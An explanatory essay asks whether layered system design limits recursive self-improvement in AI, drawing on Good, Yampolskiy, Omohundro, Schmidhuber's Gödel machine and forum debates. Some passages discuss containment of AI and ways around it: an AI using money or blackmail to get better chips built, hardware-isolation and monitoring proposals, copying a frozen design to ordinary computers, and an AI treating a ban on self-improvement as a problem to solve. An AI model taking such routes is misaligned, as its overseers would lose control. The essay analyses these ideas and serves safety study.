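# Whether layered system architecture limits recursive self-improvement in AI

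## What layered design and recursive self-improvement are

Recursive self-improvement is the repeated improvement of an AI system in which each gain also increases the ability to make the next one. People have written about it since the 1960s, mostly because such a system might quickly surpass human ability and leave people little time to react.

Layered architecture means building a computer system in layers, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top, and designing each layer so that those above can use it but not alter it. AI systems run on such layers too. Some people argue that runaway self-improvement is unlikely because an AI near the top cannot alter most of what it depends on, and because nobody has yet demonstrated a system that keeps redesigning itself. Others reply that an AI could improve a lot without changing the lower layers, build a successor (a new system that it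 designs or helps to build), or have people change the lower layers for it.

### Layers and interfaces

When a word processor saves a letter, its code calls an operation named "write" and passes along the text. The operating system finds free space on the disk, updates an index of which pieces belong to which file, and keeps enough records to recover after a power cut. None of this appears in the word processor's code, so the letter still saves if the owner replaces a spinning disk with a solid-state drive. Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) also uses files as a running example, in which a file appears to the program above it as only a sequence of bytes with a few operations for reading and changing it.

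An interface is the set of operations by which one part of a system may use another. A layer is a part that offers services to the parts above it through a fixed interface and hides how it works. Lampson adds that code in a lower layer may not call code in a higher one. Engineers at Microsoft once divided Windows into about 50 layers on this principle. Then someone proposed using celebrity voices for the system's alert sounds. The voices needed copyright protection, so code at level 10 ended up calling code at level 45. The tool that checks new code rejected the code, and the developers could not work out what they had done wrong.

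Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gave the classic reasons for accepting such rules. Separate groups can work on separate parts with little communication, engineers can change one part drastically without changing the rest, and a newcomer can study the system one part at a time. These benefits depend on how the system is divided. Parnas divided a small indexing program in two ways and compared them. A change in how the program stored its text affected every part when each part matched a processing step, but only one part when each part hid one design decision from the others.

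Some boundaries between layers are conventions that keep large projects manageable, while the machine enforces others. Lampson notes that a program's author can always hack into an ordinary module that the program uses, but not into an operating system that isolates the programs running on it. Interfaces also tend to outlast the code behind them, because so many other parts depend on them. Lampson compares a successful interface to the neck of an hourglass, with many programs above and many implementations below, and reckons that it can live for decades. One of his examples is a processor's instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out.

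### The stack beneath an AI system

A stack is all the layers a system depends on. Lampson's stack for Gmail in 2020 runs down through a browser, Windows 10 and the x86 instruction set to an AMD processor and its individual transistors. The stack of a present-day AI system is similar near the bottom, but higher up it has an unusual layer that nobody wrote, the weights. These are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network behaves. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the trained model that gives it prompts, tools and memory.

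The times below are rough, and vary a good deal between companies.

| Layer | Who changes it, and by what act | Time for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers produce a new design and a factory manufactures it | Usually years for a new design; months to buy and install more of an existing one |
| System software (operating system, compilers, libraries that run calculations on the chips) | Engineers edit the code, test it and install the new version | Hours for a patch, months for a large revision |
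| Training code and data | Researchers, and more and more often AI agents, edit files and assemble examples | Minutes to weeks, with no effect on any model until someone trains one |
| Weights | Staff start a training run, which recalculates the numbers | Hours or days for a small adjustment, weeks or months for a large new model |
| Scaffold | Developers, users or the model itself edit prompts, tools, stored notes or control code | Seconds to days |

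*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports the contrast between the bottom two rows. It describes changes to weights as slow, expensive and stable, with effects across everything the model does. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster, easier to undo and more specific to a setting.

Training code fits a little awkwardly into a stack, because a running model depends on its chips but doesn't use the code that trained it. An engineer who rewrites that code may greatly change the next model, but doesn't affect the current one.

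A layer is fixed if the system under discussion cannot change it during a given process, so it makes little sense to call a layer fixed without naming the process and the period. Weights normally stay the same during an afternoon's programming task, although in test-time training a system adjusts its weights while in use. Over a year, a company may replace the weights of its main model several times.

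### From self-modification to recursive self-improvement

Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, weights or structure, whether or not the changes improve it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the term more narrowly, for changes that bring no improvement, such as those in a computer virus whose code varies from copy to copy so that scanners miss it.

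In his scheme, self-improvement makes a program better at its job without changing its basic method, and the gains tend to shrink. His example is an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20 percent gain and the second 3 percent, and after a few more, further passes would change nothing.

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim, since the system must also get better at improving itself. Yampolskiy thinks such a system could repeatedly replace its method with a completely different one. In 2015 he knew of no working example. He doesn't count a system that buys more memory, because it performs better without getting better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. That seems too strict for AI research, where more computing power lets a human or artificial researcher test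 more ideas. Still, the distinction is useful because buying chips and redesigning them change the bottom layer in very different ways.

Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursively self-improving system must be able to rewrite all of itself. He suggests that some code, such as the part that holds the system's goals or checks proposed changes, may have to stay the same from version to version, much as certain stretches of DNA stay the same across related species. If so, a system could have a fixed layer and still improve recursively.

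For present-day systems Ren and colleagues offer a more exact definition. They write an AI agent, meaning a model together with the scaffold that lets it act, as a pair: Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ). Here θ is the weights, Σ is the scaffold and t marks the version. In slightly simplified form, self-improvement is then an update:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ)

E is whatever the agent's own activity produces to guide change, such as the results of its attempts or the edits it proposes. U is the rule that turns E into a lasting change in the weights or the scaffold. Text that accumulates during a conversation does not count, because it disappears afterward. The process becomes recursive when the agent can edit U itself. For example, an agent might store a routine for rewriting its tools and later rewrite that routine. The formula has no symbol for chips or system software, so a system could meet this definition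 repeatedly while its bottom layers stayed unchanged.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that the new version is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines "better" as better according to some evaluator, which might be a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human judge. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria or the improvement procedure. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys describe the bounded kind, though the survey could not cover unpublished work at AI companies. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviews 45 experimental systems and finds that the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. In practice, then, the part that stays fixed is often this procedure, which sits far above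 the chips in the system's layers.

### Good's argument

The best-known argument for expecting runaway recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965). Good reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since design is one of those activities. It could therefore design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

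Good's argument does not require any machine to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reads Good as describing machines that help design more capable successors, a process that could run through many AI agents, people and computers at once. The argument does need more intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation, a premise the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit in the version Yampolskiy summarises. If each successive generation were much harder to design, progress could continue but slow down. Good's two steps also leave out how long it takes to turn a design into a machine, which depends heavily on which layers the design changes.

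### Three processes with one name

People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI capability into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no people. METR decided not to use it as a technical term.

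When asking about layers, it helps to separate three processes: improving a model's scaffold, using AI to do AI research, and having a model alter its own workings. Each offers a way to fix a programming agent that keeps failing at long jobs because it loses track of early instructions.

The agent could improve its scaffold, for example by adding a file of notes and a line in its prompt telling it to reread the file before each step. The weights, system software and chips would stay the same. Layering doesn't hinder this kind of change and probably helps, since the agent can try an edit and undo it without changing the layers below. It is unclear how much a model with unchanged weights can gain this way.

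The agent could instead do AI research: write training examples about long jobs, adjust the training code and launch a run that produces a successor. The running agent changes none of the layers it runs on. But it needs permission to use the computers, the run takes time, and the supply of chips limits how many ideas it can try. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is about this process. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Yampolskiy would call the work of a mixed team of people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, and keep "direct" for a system responsible for all the changes itself. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that AI assisting research does not show that better AI makes the assistance stronger, and that neither shows that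 the process could sustain itself with little human direction.

A model could also alter its own workings, by editing its weights directly or changing the structure of its network. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* reserves the label "hard" for changes that go beyond the weights, such as a system replacing one kind of network component with another while keeping its memories and goals. The post describes this example as completely unrealistic. Layering bears most directly on self-modification, because a running model ordinarily has no operation for writing to its own weights. But the weights are stored in files, and anyone with permission to write to those files can change them, so the barrier is access. Regardless of layering, an agent with full access would still have to work out which weights to change, and researchers understand only part of how a large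 network's weights produce its behaviour. Another forum post, *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, points to a lack of good methods for verifying improvements a model makes to its own workings, and suggests that these improvements might not carry over to other models.

A barrier to one of these processes can leave another unaffected. Write-protected weights stop the agent from editing itself in the middle of a job, but not from writing the training code for its successor. A shortage of chips could delay the successor for months while the scaffold improves every day. A layer the AI cannot access may still change because engineers adopt the AI's suggestion or because a company wants a faster product. Whether improvement can continue therefore depends less on how many layers the AI cannot access than on which layers must change and whether the AI can change them or have them changed.

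## The argument that fixed layers prevent or slow self-modification

The sceptics' case starts with chips, the layer hardest for an AI to change. The parts of this case come from separate online exchanges between 2008 and 2014, in which mostly pseudonymous commenters replied to people who expected a self-improving AI to far surpass humans within weeks or even hours. The sceptics expected self-improvement to be slow rather than impossible, because an AI would keep needing changes that it could not easily make by itself.

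### The processor argument

*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the questions about risk that Alexander Kruel sent to AI researchers from 2011 to 2013. In one, he asked how likely an AI with roughly professional human skill at science and programming was to modify itself into something vastly more capable within hours, days or five years. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel twice invited readers of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, to improve the questions. In one of these discussions, a commenter asked why anyone expected such rapid change and gave an argument based on how processors work.

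Engineers design a processor so that no sequence of instructions can alter its hardware irreversibly. A running program changes the voltages that represent ones and zeros, but not the transistors or wires, and a reset returns the voltages to a known starting state. Altering the silicon would take far more energy than the circuits can deliver. The commenter also thought engineers could be confident of getting this right, because they write a specification for the chip and run programs that check the design against it. These checks take good algorithms and a lot of computing power, but nothing like general intelligence.

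Another commenter imagined that a program might improve anyway by recompiling itself (translating its source code into faster machine code), spreading over several processors, discovering undocumented instructions and eventually tinkering with the electrical currents inside the chip. Only the tinkering would change the hardware, and the commenter did not know exactly how it would work.

If software cannot improve the chip it runs on, any improvement loop that includes better hardware has to go outside the chip, usually through people who must approve, pay for, manufacture and install the new design. One participant in the thread asked about an AI that designs a better machine and uses money or blackmail to get people to build it. The sceptic agreed that this could happen, but not that it would be fast. Years might pass between improvements, and the rest of the world would be improving too.

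A fully automated chip factory would remove the people, but the sceptic pointed out that building the first one takes robots and machinery far beyond anything normally attached to a computer. Even an AI somewhat smarter than people would probably make expensive mistakes, because it wouldn't have all the relevant facts. The questioner conceded part of this, agreeing that if no program on existing hardware can design such a factory, people will remain involved until better hardware arrives, and for one more round after that.

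The delay matters because it sets the generation time, which is how long one full round of improvement takes. If each round doubles an AI's ability at some task, ten rounds multiply it by about a thousand. Those ten rounds take ten days if the generation time is one day, but twenty years if it is two years, which is long enough for competitors to build their own systems and for governments to pass laws.

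The most serious reply in the thread was that an AI might improve its software first, and by the time it needed new chips it might be clever enough to get them easily. The sceptic answered that a program eventually gets all it can out of its hardware, and expected that well before then the next improvement would take more cleverness than the program had. Some problems also stay intractable however clever the solver is. But that doesn't show how close AI software is to any limit, and engineers often settle for approximate answers when exact ones would take too long.

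Neither side offered a measurement. One commenter tried to show how much people overlook by claiming that a computer had proved a chess endgame of two bishops against two knights to be a win. Nobody could find a record of this proof. Computers had shown that two bishops can beat a single knight, but the sceptic thought such exhaustive search was a poor model of general intelligence.

### Putting an AI's design in fixed chips

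The processor argument leaves an AI free to change everything above the chips. In a September 2014 comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, NxGenSentience proposed moving more of the AI into the fixed layer. Bostrom had compared AI progress to a train that might not slow down at "Humanville Station", meaning that AI might pass very quickly from human level to far beyond it. NxGenSentience asked why engineers could not make the train stop there.

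One proposal was to build the first human-level AIs from application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for one job. An ordinary processor runs whatever program someone loads, but changing what one of these chips does largely means making another chip. The machines would have no WiFi or network sockets, and interlocks would guard against tampering. They would send status reports through a one-way channel they could not control, much as a pacemaker can transmit readings without any action by the wearer. People would lock up the machines' replacement power cells, so that an AI with a drive to keep running would have a reason to behave.

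NxGenSentience took the human brain as a model. People can't make themselves superintelligent by reprogramming themselves, because neurons have physical limits and people can change their "software" only by learning, which is slow. NxGenSentience thought this slowness had been good for the species because it protected people from quick, dangerous changes.

Another commenter, leplen, thought the comparison failed because nobody understands the brains that evolution gave people, whereas someone would probably understand the first human-level AI very well. An AI as intelligent as a human could then understand its own design too. NxGenSentience accepted this, but replied that understanding a design does not give an AI the means to change it. A person can read about brain chemistry on PubMed, a database of medical research, and still be unable to raise the level of a growth factor in one part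 of the brain by thinking about it. Similarly, an AI might find its own circuit diagrams on the internet but still need a chip factory to act on them. Its owners could watch for attempts to take over a factory and intervene.

This argument is stronger than the hope that an AI won't understand itself, which becomes less plausible as AI gets more capable. But the brain comparison also shows that frozen chips might leave much of the AI able to change. Brains learn by changing the connections between neurons, and an AI with a fixed design would likewise need writable memory to learn. What it writes there could make it more capable. leplen also asked why such an AI would need a chip factory when it could write a software copy of itself for ordinary computers. Freezing the design would make mistakes in it harder to correct, because the owners too would need new chips.

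AI companies today do nearly the opposite of what NxGenSentience proposed. Their chips can run many different models, so they can replace a model without changing the hardware. The proposal is therefore a safety measure that someone could adopt, and gives no reason to expect current systems to improve slowly. Sebastian_Hagen, answering a different suggestion for limiting AI in the same discussion, doubted that people would hold back from building stronger AI. It offers economic and military advantages, so research would probably continue unless countries found a way to coordinate.

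Processors already support a weaker version of the idea. They run code at numbered privilege levels called rings, and code in an outer ring cannot normally rewrite code in an inner one. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that a good start would be to reserve the innermost ring for a small, reliable routine that would stop an AI from making itself unstable or giving itself new permissions. A critic of a similar proposal to protect an AI's goals in the innermost ring pointed out that the AI could leave its goals alone and change the code that predicts which actions would satisfy them.

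### Replacing parts of a running program

Software can be hard to change even when nothing forbids it. On 1 December 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a post about what happens when a process that is good at improving other processes works on itself. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, such a process should either stall or take off, with only a tiny chance of progressing at anything like a human pace. One reader objected in the comments that nobody can replace parts of a running program and expect it to keep working, unless the program is trivial.

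The reader gave the example of the part of an AI that retrieves stored objects. Other parts depend on how it behaves, perhaps in ways that nobody wrote down, so replacing it with a faster version may break them. The reader thought a swap would work only in a very modular system, one that engineers had divided into parts that pass little between them. Early AIs probably wouldn't be built this way, because very modular systems are inefficient. Far more AIs would therefore die than survive when modifying their own minds, and they would also run out of easy improvements. The reader concluded that takeoff was possible but would be slow, an outcome Yudkowsky's post had all but ruled out.

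Taken literally, the objection is wrong. Other readers pointed out that programmers have replaced parts of running programs since the early days of the Lisp programming language, around 1960. Telephone switches and network routers allow this because their owners can hardly ever turn them off. A system that must work 99.9999 percent of the time can be down for only about 32 seconds a year, and one restart could use up all of that. Engineers also build these systems so that each component can crash and restart separately. To gain efficiency, a programmer can write modular code and let a compiler merge the pieces into faster, much more tangled code.

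An AI could also save the new version, shut down and restart. Or it could test the new version on a second machine while the old one kept running, so a failed attempt would waste only some computing time.

This makes swapping parts much less dangerous than the reader thought, but finding a better part may still be hard. Yudkowsky's reply assumed that the AI would understand its own code and could therefore make changes for good reasons instead of at random. He conceded that a poorly written AI might start out as the kind of mess the reader described, gain much less from modifying itself and probably get stuck. Modern models are closer to that mess than to the AI he had in mind, so the reader had a point about the difficulty of surgery. These models' weights contain no separate memory-retrieval part for an engineer to unplug, and although new weights are easy to load, better ones usually take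 a training run.

### The argument in numbered steps

The sceptics' arguments combine roughly as follows. The label after each premise shows whether it concerns what is possible or only speed.

1. A program cannot substantially improve the chip it runs on by executing instructions. (Possibility)
2. While its chips stay the same, an AI can improve its software only up to a limit, and it reaches that limit before it far surpasses people. (Possibility)
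3. An AI cannot yet design, manufacture and install better chips without people. (Possibility)
4. Each round of improvement that passes through people and factories takes a long time, often years. (Speed)
5. Changes to an AI's own software are slow too, because its parts depend on one another and many changes break something. (Speed)
6. Other people and other AI systems keep improving in the meantime. (Speed)

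Conclusion: an AI that improves itself will do so gradually, and will not suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.

NxGenSentience's proposal would add the premise that the AI's core design is in chips it cannot alter and that its owners can stop it from getting other chips. Designers have to make this premise true. If it held, the AI could not change its core design without help, however much time it had.

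The claim about software limits (2) matters most. If better software alone could take an AI far beyond human ability, it would hardly matter that programs can't rewire chips or that factories are slow, because the AI would not need new chips until late in the process. This claim also has the least support, since the sceptics defended it with general remarks about intractable problems. The claim about people (3) is true today, but more automation could make it false. The premises about speed cannot rule out runaway improvement. If each round took two years but still made the next one more productive, the gains would keep compounding, though people would have more time to react.

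### Processors that software can update

Many processors accept changes from software, which complicates the claim that a program can't improve its own chip (1). In Intel and AMD processors, a small program inside the chip, called microcode, breaks some complicated instructions into smaller steps. In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong, and Intel had to offer replacement chips, at a cost of about $475 million. Its next generation of processors accepted microcode updates. In 2018 manufacturers used such updates to help protect computers against Spectre, a security flaw that could let one program read another's private data.

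A microcode update fits the original processor argument well. The computer loads it into a small memory on the chip at every start, and it disappears when the power goes off. No transistor or wire changes. But the argument can't rest on reversibility, because a reversible change could still be a big improvement if the computer reloaded it at every start. And some irreversible changes don't weaken the argument. On certain phones and game consoles, installing an update permanently blows tiny fuses inside the chip to prevent a return to the older version. This breaks the rule that instructions never permanently alter hardware, but it doesn't make the chip any faster.

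That is why the first premise above says "substantially improve". Microcode updates give little reason to doubt that premise. They can correct errors or change how a processor handles an instruction, but they cannot add memory or arithmetic circuits, and security updates have often made processors slightly slower. Software can also raise the clock speed of some chips, but heat limits the increase.

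Field-programmable gate arrays are a harder case for the sceptics, because software can change the connections between circuits on these chips by loading a file. A program could therefore install a new circuit design in seconds. But the number of circuit elements stays the same, and a design usually runs slower on such a chip than on one made for it. AI companies mostly train large models on other kinds of chip.

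Manufacturers also try to control who can update a processor's microcode. They digitally sign each update, and the processor rejects any update without a valid signature. In 2025 security researchers at Google showed that a flaw in AMD's signature check let someone with full control of a machine load their own microcode. As a demonstration, they made the instruction for generating random numbers always return 4.

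The sceptics therefore have to concede that even the bottom layer is not completely fixed, and that some of its protection depends on permissions an attacker might get around. They can still deny that an AI could turn an old chip into a much better one. But a fixed chip does little to protect the layers above it. A reset restores the processor but leaves any changes the AI has saved to its weights, training code or scaffold.

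## The argument that an AI could improve by going around fixed layers

People who reject the sceptics' conclusion mostly accept that a program can't rewire its chip, but think an AI could get most of the benefit in other ways. It could store its improvements as data, build a successor, change only the parts it can reach while adding helpers, or have people build a better machine.

### Changing data instead of code

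An AI with fixed code can still act differently when the rules of thumb, plans or memories it reads from storage change. A spreadsheet program similarly runs the same code whether it opens a shopping list or a model of a national economy. Modern AI models depend heavily on stored data. The program that runs a model does much the same arithmetic whatever the weights are, so loading a different file of weights can take the system from poor to good at programming without changing the code.

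*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a system that improves mainly by changing what it has learned. AERA starts with a small "seed" of code from its designers. As it runs, it builds models of its surroundings and of itself, and drops components that perform badly. A prototype learned to take part in live conversation by observing people. The designers barred AERA from rewriting some parts, including the one that manages its motivations, because changing that part might lead it to break the constraints they had set. AERA therefore improved despite having the kind of fixed core that Yampolskiy described, although learning to hold a conversation is weak evidence of how much such a system could improve.

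Stored data can also describe an entire new program, which another program, called an interpreter, reads and carries out one instruction at a time. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009) suggested in *AGI-08 Talk* that an AI unable to change its own source code might develop an interpreted layer on top of it and make its changes there.

This is possible in principle because ordinary computers are universal: with enough memory and time, any of them can do any calculation that another can. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine could imitate any other by reading a description of it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) repeats the standard result that an ordinary computer can emulate (imitate step by step) any other known computer. But universality doesn't guarantee speed. An old processor can emulate a new one and get the same answers, but more slowly. An AI could therefore use emulation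 to run a new software design, but not to match the speed of a faster chip.

Emulation also makes programs run slower. The interpreter has to fetch, decode and carry out each instruction in the emulated program, which may take dozens of the processor's own instructions. Suppose the slowdown is a factor of 50, and an AI replaces a crude way of sorting a list, which takes about n² steps for n items, with an emulated method that takes about n log₂ n. For 100 items, the crude method needs 10,000 steps and the emulated one about 33,000 including the slowdown, so the change makes sorting slower. For a million items, the crude method needs a trillion steps and the emulated one about a billion, so sorting becomes about 1,000 times faster. Running the interpreter inside another interpreter would multiply the slowdown again, to a factor of 2,500. Translating the new program into machine code beforehand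 avoids most of the slowdown, if the system can run the result.

A participant in the forum discussion *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy* asked whether emulation might count as self-modification. The original code doesn't change, but most of the system's behaviour may come from the new design. A reply distinguished between how deep an improving system can reach, from source code down to logic gates and physics, and how complex an optimisation it can carry out. An emulated design reaches no deeper than the original system, but it could still be much more sophisticated.

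So the chips, the system software and the original code can all stay fixed while the AI improves. The AI needs writable memory, spare computing time and a better design to store in that memory. Universality guarantees that the computer could run a better design if it fits in memory, but it doesn't help the AI find one.

### Building a successor

An AI can build a successor without changing itself. Everything about the successor can be different, except that it must run on existing chips. The AI needs to know how to build AI systems and needs a computer. To build a model like today's, it also needs training data and enough computing power for a training run.

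leplen used this to answer the proposal to put an AI's design in fixed chips. If the AI can find out its own design, universality implies that an ordinary computer could run the same design as software, which is much easier to edit. leplen thought moving the design to software would be trivial. It would certainly be easier than copying a human brain, but the copy might run far more slowly, since a chip made for one job can be many times faster at it than an ordinary processor. The copy would also need whatever the AI had learned, which a circuit diagram doesn't contain. And the AI would need access to an ordinary computer, which the proposal was meant to deny it. The fixed chips would therefore protect people much less than the isolation and monitoring around them.

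An AI that builds a successor also avoids the risk of disabling itself. But Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, pointed out in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*) that a flawed successor might be too powerful to stop, or that stopping it might be unethical.

### Changing some parts or creating helpers

A fixed layer seldom covers everything in a system. In his July 2015 LessWrong post *Self-improvement without self-modification*, Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI risk, argued that an AI doesn't need access to all its code to improve. It could modify part of itself or create sub-agents, which are separate programs that do part of its work.

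A program could change part of itself by rewriting only the functions it is not using at that moment. An AI might, for instance, replace its routine for recognising images while leaving its planning code as it is. Omohundro made a similar point about sub-agents, which he called proxy agents and which could do modified computations that the original system could not do itself. A proxy agent might be a simple program that checks arithmetic or a separate model trained to read X-rays.

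In both cases a core stays fixed, typically the part that assigns work and judges the results. The improvable parts therefore have to account for most of what limits the system. If the core takes up a tenth of the running time, improving everything else cannot make the system more than ten times faster. A core with poor judgement may also fail to recognise a helper's best answer. Helpers could gradually take over the planning and judging too, but then they would amount to a successor.

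*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* gives a reason to think partial changes could add up to a large improvement. It divides self-improvement into about 30 sublevels, from hardware to the AI's main algorithm, and suggests that returns diminish within each sublevel but that gains on different sublevels may multiply. If every sublevel improved by 20 percent, the total gain would be a factor of about 237, and if one sublevel couldn't be changed, it would still be about 198. Gains of 10 percent would give a factor of about 17. But real gains overlap. Speeding up a routine is worthless if a better algorithm no longer uses it, and a fixed chip might rule out improvements on several sublevels at once.

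### Having people build the better machine

An AI can also improve a layer it cannot change directly, even the chips it runs on, by giving people a better design for it. This requires people who want the new design, and the money, factories and time to produce it.

An AI could influence chip design without tricking anyone, because a chip company may ask it for a better design and willingly build the result. Competition adds pressure, since a company that turns down a useful improvement may fall behind one that accepts it. But people can test, change or reject the design, so the AI does not control the whole process. The sceptics accepted that an AI could improve this way but argued that it would be slow.

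### Why most goals might give an AI a reason to improve

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any goal, even playing chess, gives a system a reason to improve itself in all these ways, if it can. His argument concerns systems that foresee the consequences of their actions and choose the actions most likely to achieve their goals.

Such a system can change its own software or hardware. A faster way of searching for moves, for example, would help a chess program in every later game. Omohundro therefore expected systems to be highly motivated to find lasting improvements, whether their goal was playing chess or curing a disease. He called such motives "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

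The same reasoning makes self-modification risky for the system. A change that slightly altered its goals would also last, and might work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expected an AI to study itself closely and state its goals clearly before changing anything. He thought a ban on self-improvement would not hold for long, because a sufficiently capable AI would treat it as another problem to solve. He considered it more useful to ensure that self-improving systems behave well.

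The argument has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. More ordinary exceptions are a program that answers one question without planning ahead, and an AI that expects to run for an hour but would need a week to improve itself. For any system, the gain from self-improvement has to be worth the time and risk.

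But people can also supply the motive. If an engineer tells an AI agent to make its successor better at programming, it makes little difference whether the agent would have chosen to do so on its own. Omohundro's argument matters most for an AI that pursues its own goals over long periods, and it doesn't show that such an AI would find any improvements.

### A machine that can rewrite all its software

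Schmidhuber, also at IDSIA, designed a theoretical system that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that does the improving, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 proof used mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

"Worthwhile" means a higher expected utility. In a typical version, utility at a given time t is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

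u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value, given the current state of the machine and its environment. The utility function also takes account of the cost of computation, including the time spent looking for proofs. The machine works as follows:

1. Programmers load it with a problem-solving program, which can be mediocre, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it.
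2. They also give it axioms, statements that proofs may take as true. These describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, what the programmers know about the environment, the utility function, and the machine's initial software. One sample axiom is that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless a particular bit signals a jump.
3. The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. These programs can add to a proof only by inserting an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so an incorrect theorem cannot get in.
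4. The searcher checks whether a proof ends in the theorem it is looking for, which states that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
5. If so, the machine makes the rewrite immediately. The new software may include a completely different proof searcher.

In the fourth step's comparison, the utility of leaving the software alone includes the possibility that the machine will keep searching and find a better rewrite later. A rewrite that helps a little now but would hinder a much better one therefore fails the test. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes is globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the machine's resources.

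The hardware is still fixed. At each step it turns the machine's current state and environment into the next state by a rule that the software cannot change. The machine could in principle rewrite its utility function, but it would first have to prove that the change was good according to the old one. So the initial goal can keep its influence even though no rule protects the code that contains it.

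Steunebrink's practical work ran into a similar limit. Some programming languages let a program alter the interpreter that runs it. In theory, another interpreter runs that one, and so on forever, and the program could alter them all. In practice, the series has to end with an interpreter whose inner workings the program can't access. Steunebrink didn't regret this, because in an endless series the rules for what the machine does would be circular or have no foundation. His system, Sleight, uses one interpreter and imitates the series with a stack of saved states. A program in Sleight can inspect and change its own code and state about 50 million times a second on a desktop computer. These changes can easily cripple the program, but they can't crash the interpreter.

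In 2013 Steunebrink was still working on a full Gödel machine, and the design has not become a practical way to build AI. One reason is that, as Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must pass up some good rewrites however long it runs. It must also pass up rewrites whose proofs are too long to find with limited time and memory. Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, observed that the proof searcher is the hard part, and that building a Gödel machine that could produce general intelligence must be as hard as producing general intelligence some other way.

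A further difficulty is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the general statement that whatever it proves is true. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. This limitation complicates a machine's decision about whether to hand control to a new version that will act on its own proofs. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* says that an agent cannot formally trust its own reasoning. Steunebrink described Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle, but did not say it made the machine impossible.

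The real world is also uncertain, but in an account published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber says the machine only has to prove theorems about expected rewards, as machine learning researchers routinely do. That deals with chance, but the proofs still depend on accurate axioms. Automated provers are far more capable now than in 2013, so finding proofs is less of an obstacle. But nobody has axioms from which to prove that one set of billions of weights will write better software than another, so engineers try both and compare the results.

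### A circuit that used physics below the digital layer

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex relied on tests more than most engineers do. In a 1996 experiment, he had a computer search for a circuit by trying candidates on a real chip, without proofs or a theory of how they worked. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports that the search exploited effects that digital designers normally ignore.

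The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose connections software can change. Thompson used a corner of it containing 100 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation. He wanted a circuit that would give one steady output for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. He allowed no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish signals whose cycles lasted about 100,000 times longer.

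A desktop computer began with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that controlled the cells. It loaded each one onto the chip, played tones for five seconds and scored how different the outputs were. Then it kept the best setting, combined and mutated the others, favoring high scorers, and repeated the process. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit had no visible faults. The gradual scoring was important, because earlier attempts had failed when Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the level that counts as a digital one.

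The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Designers normally treat a logic cell as giving a zero or a one and ignore how its transistors produce that value. The search did not follow this convention and used whatever physical effects the transistors produced.

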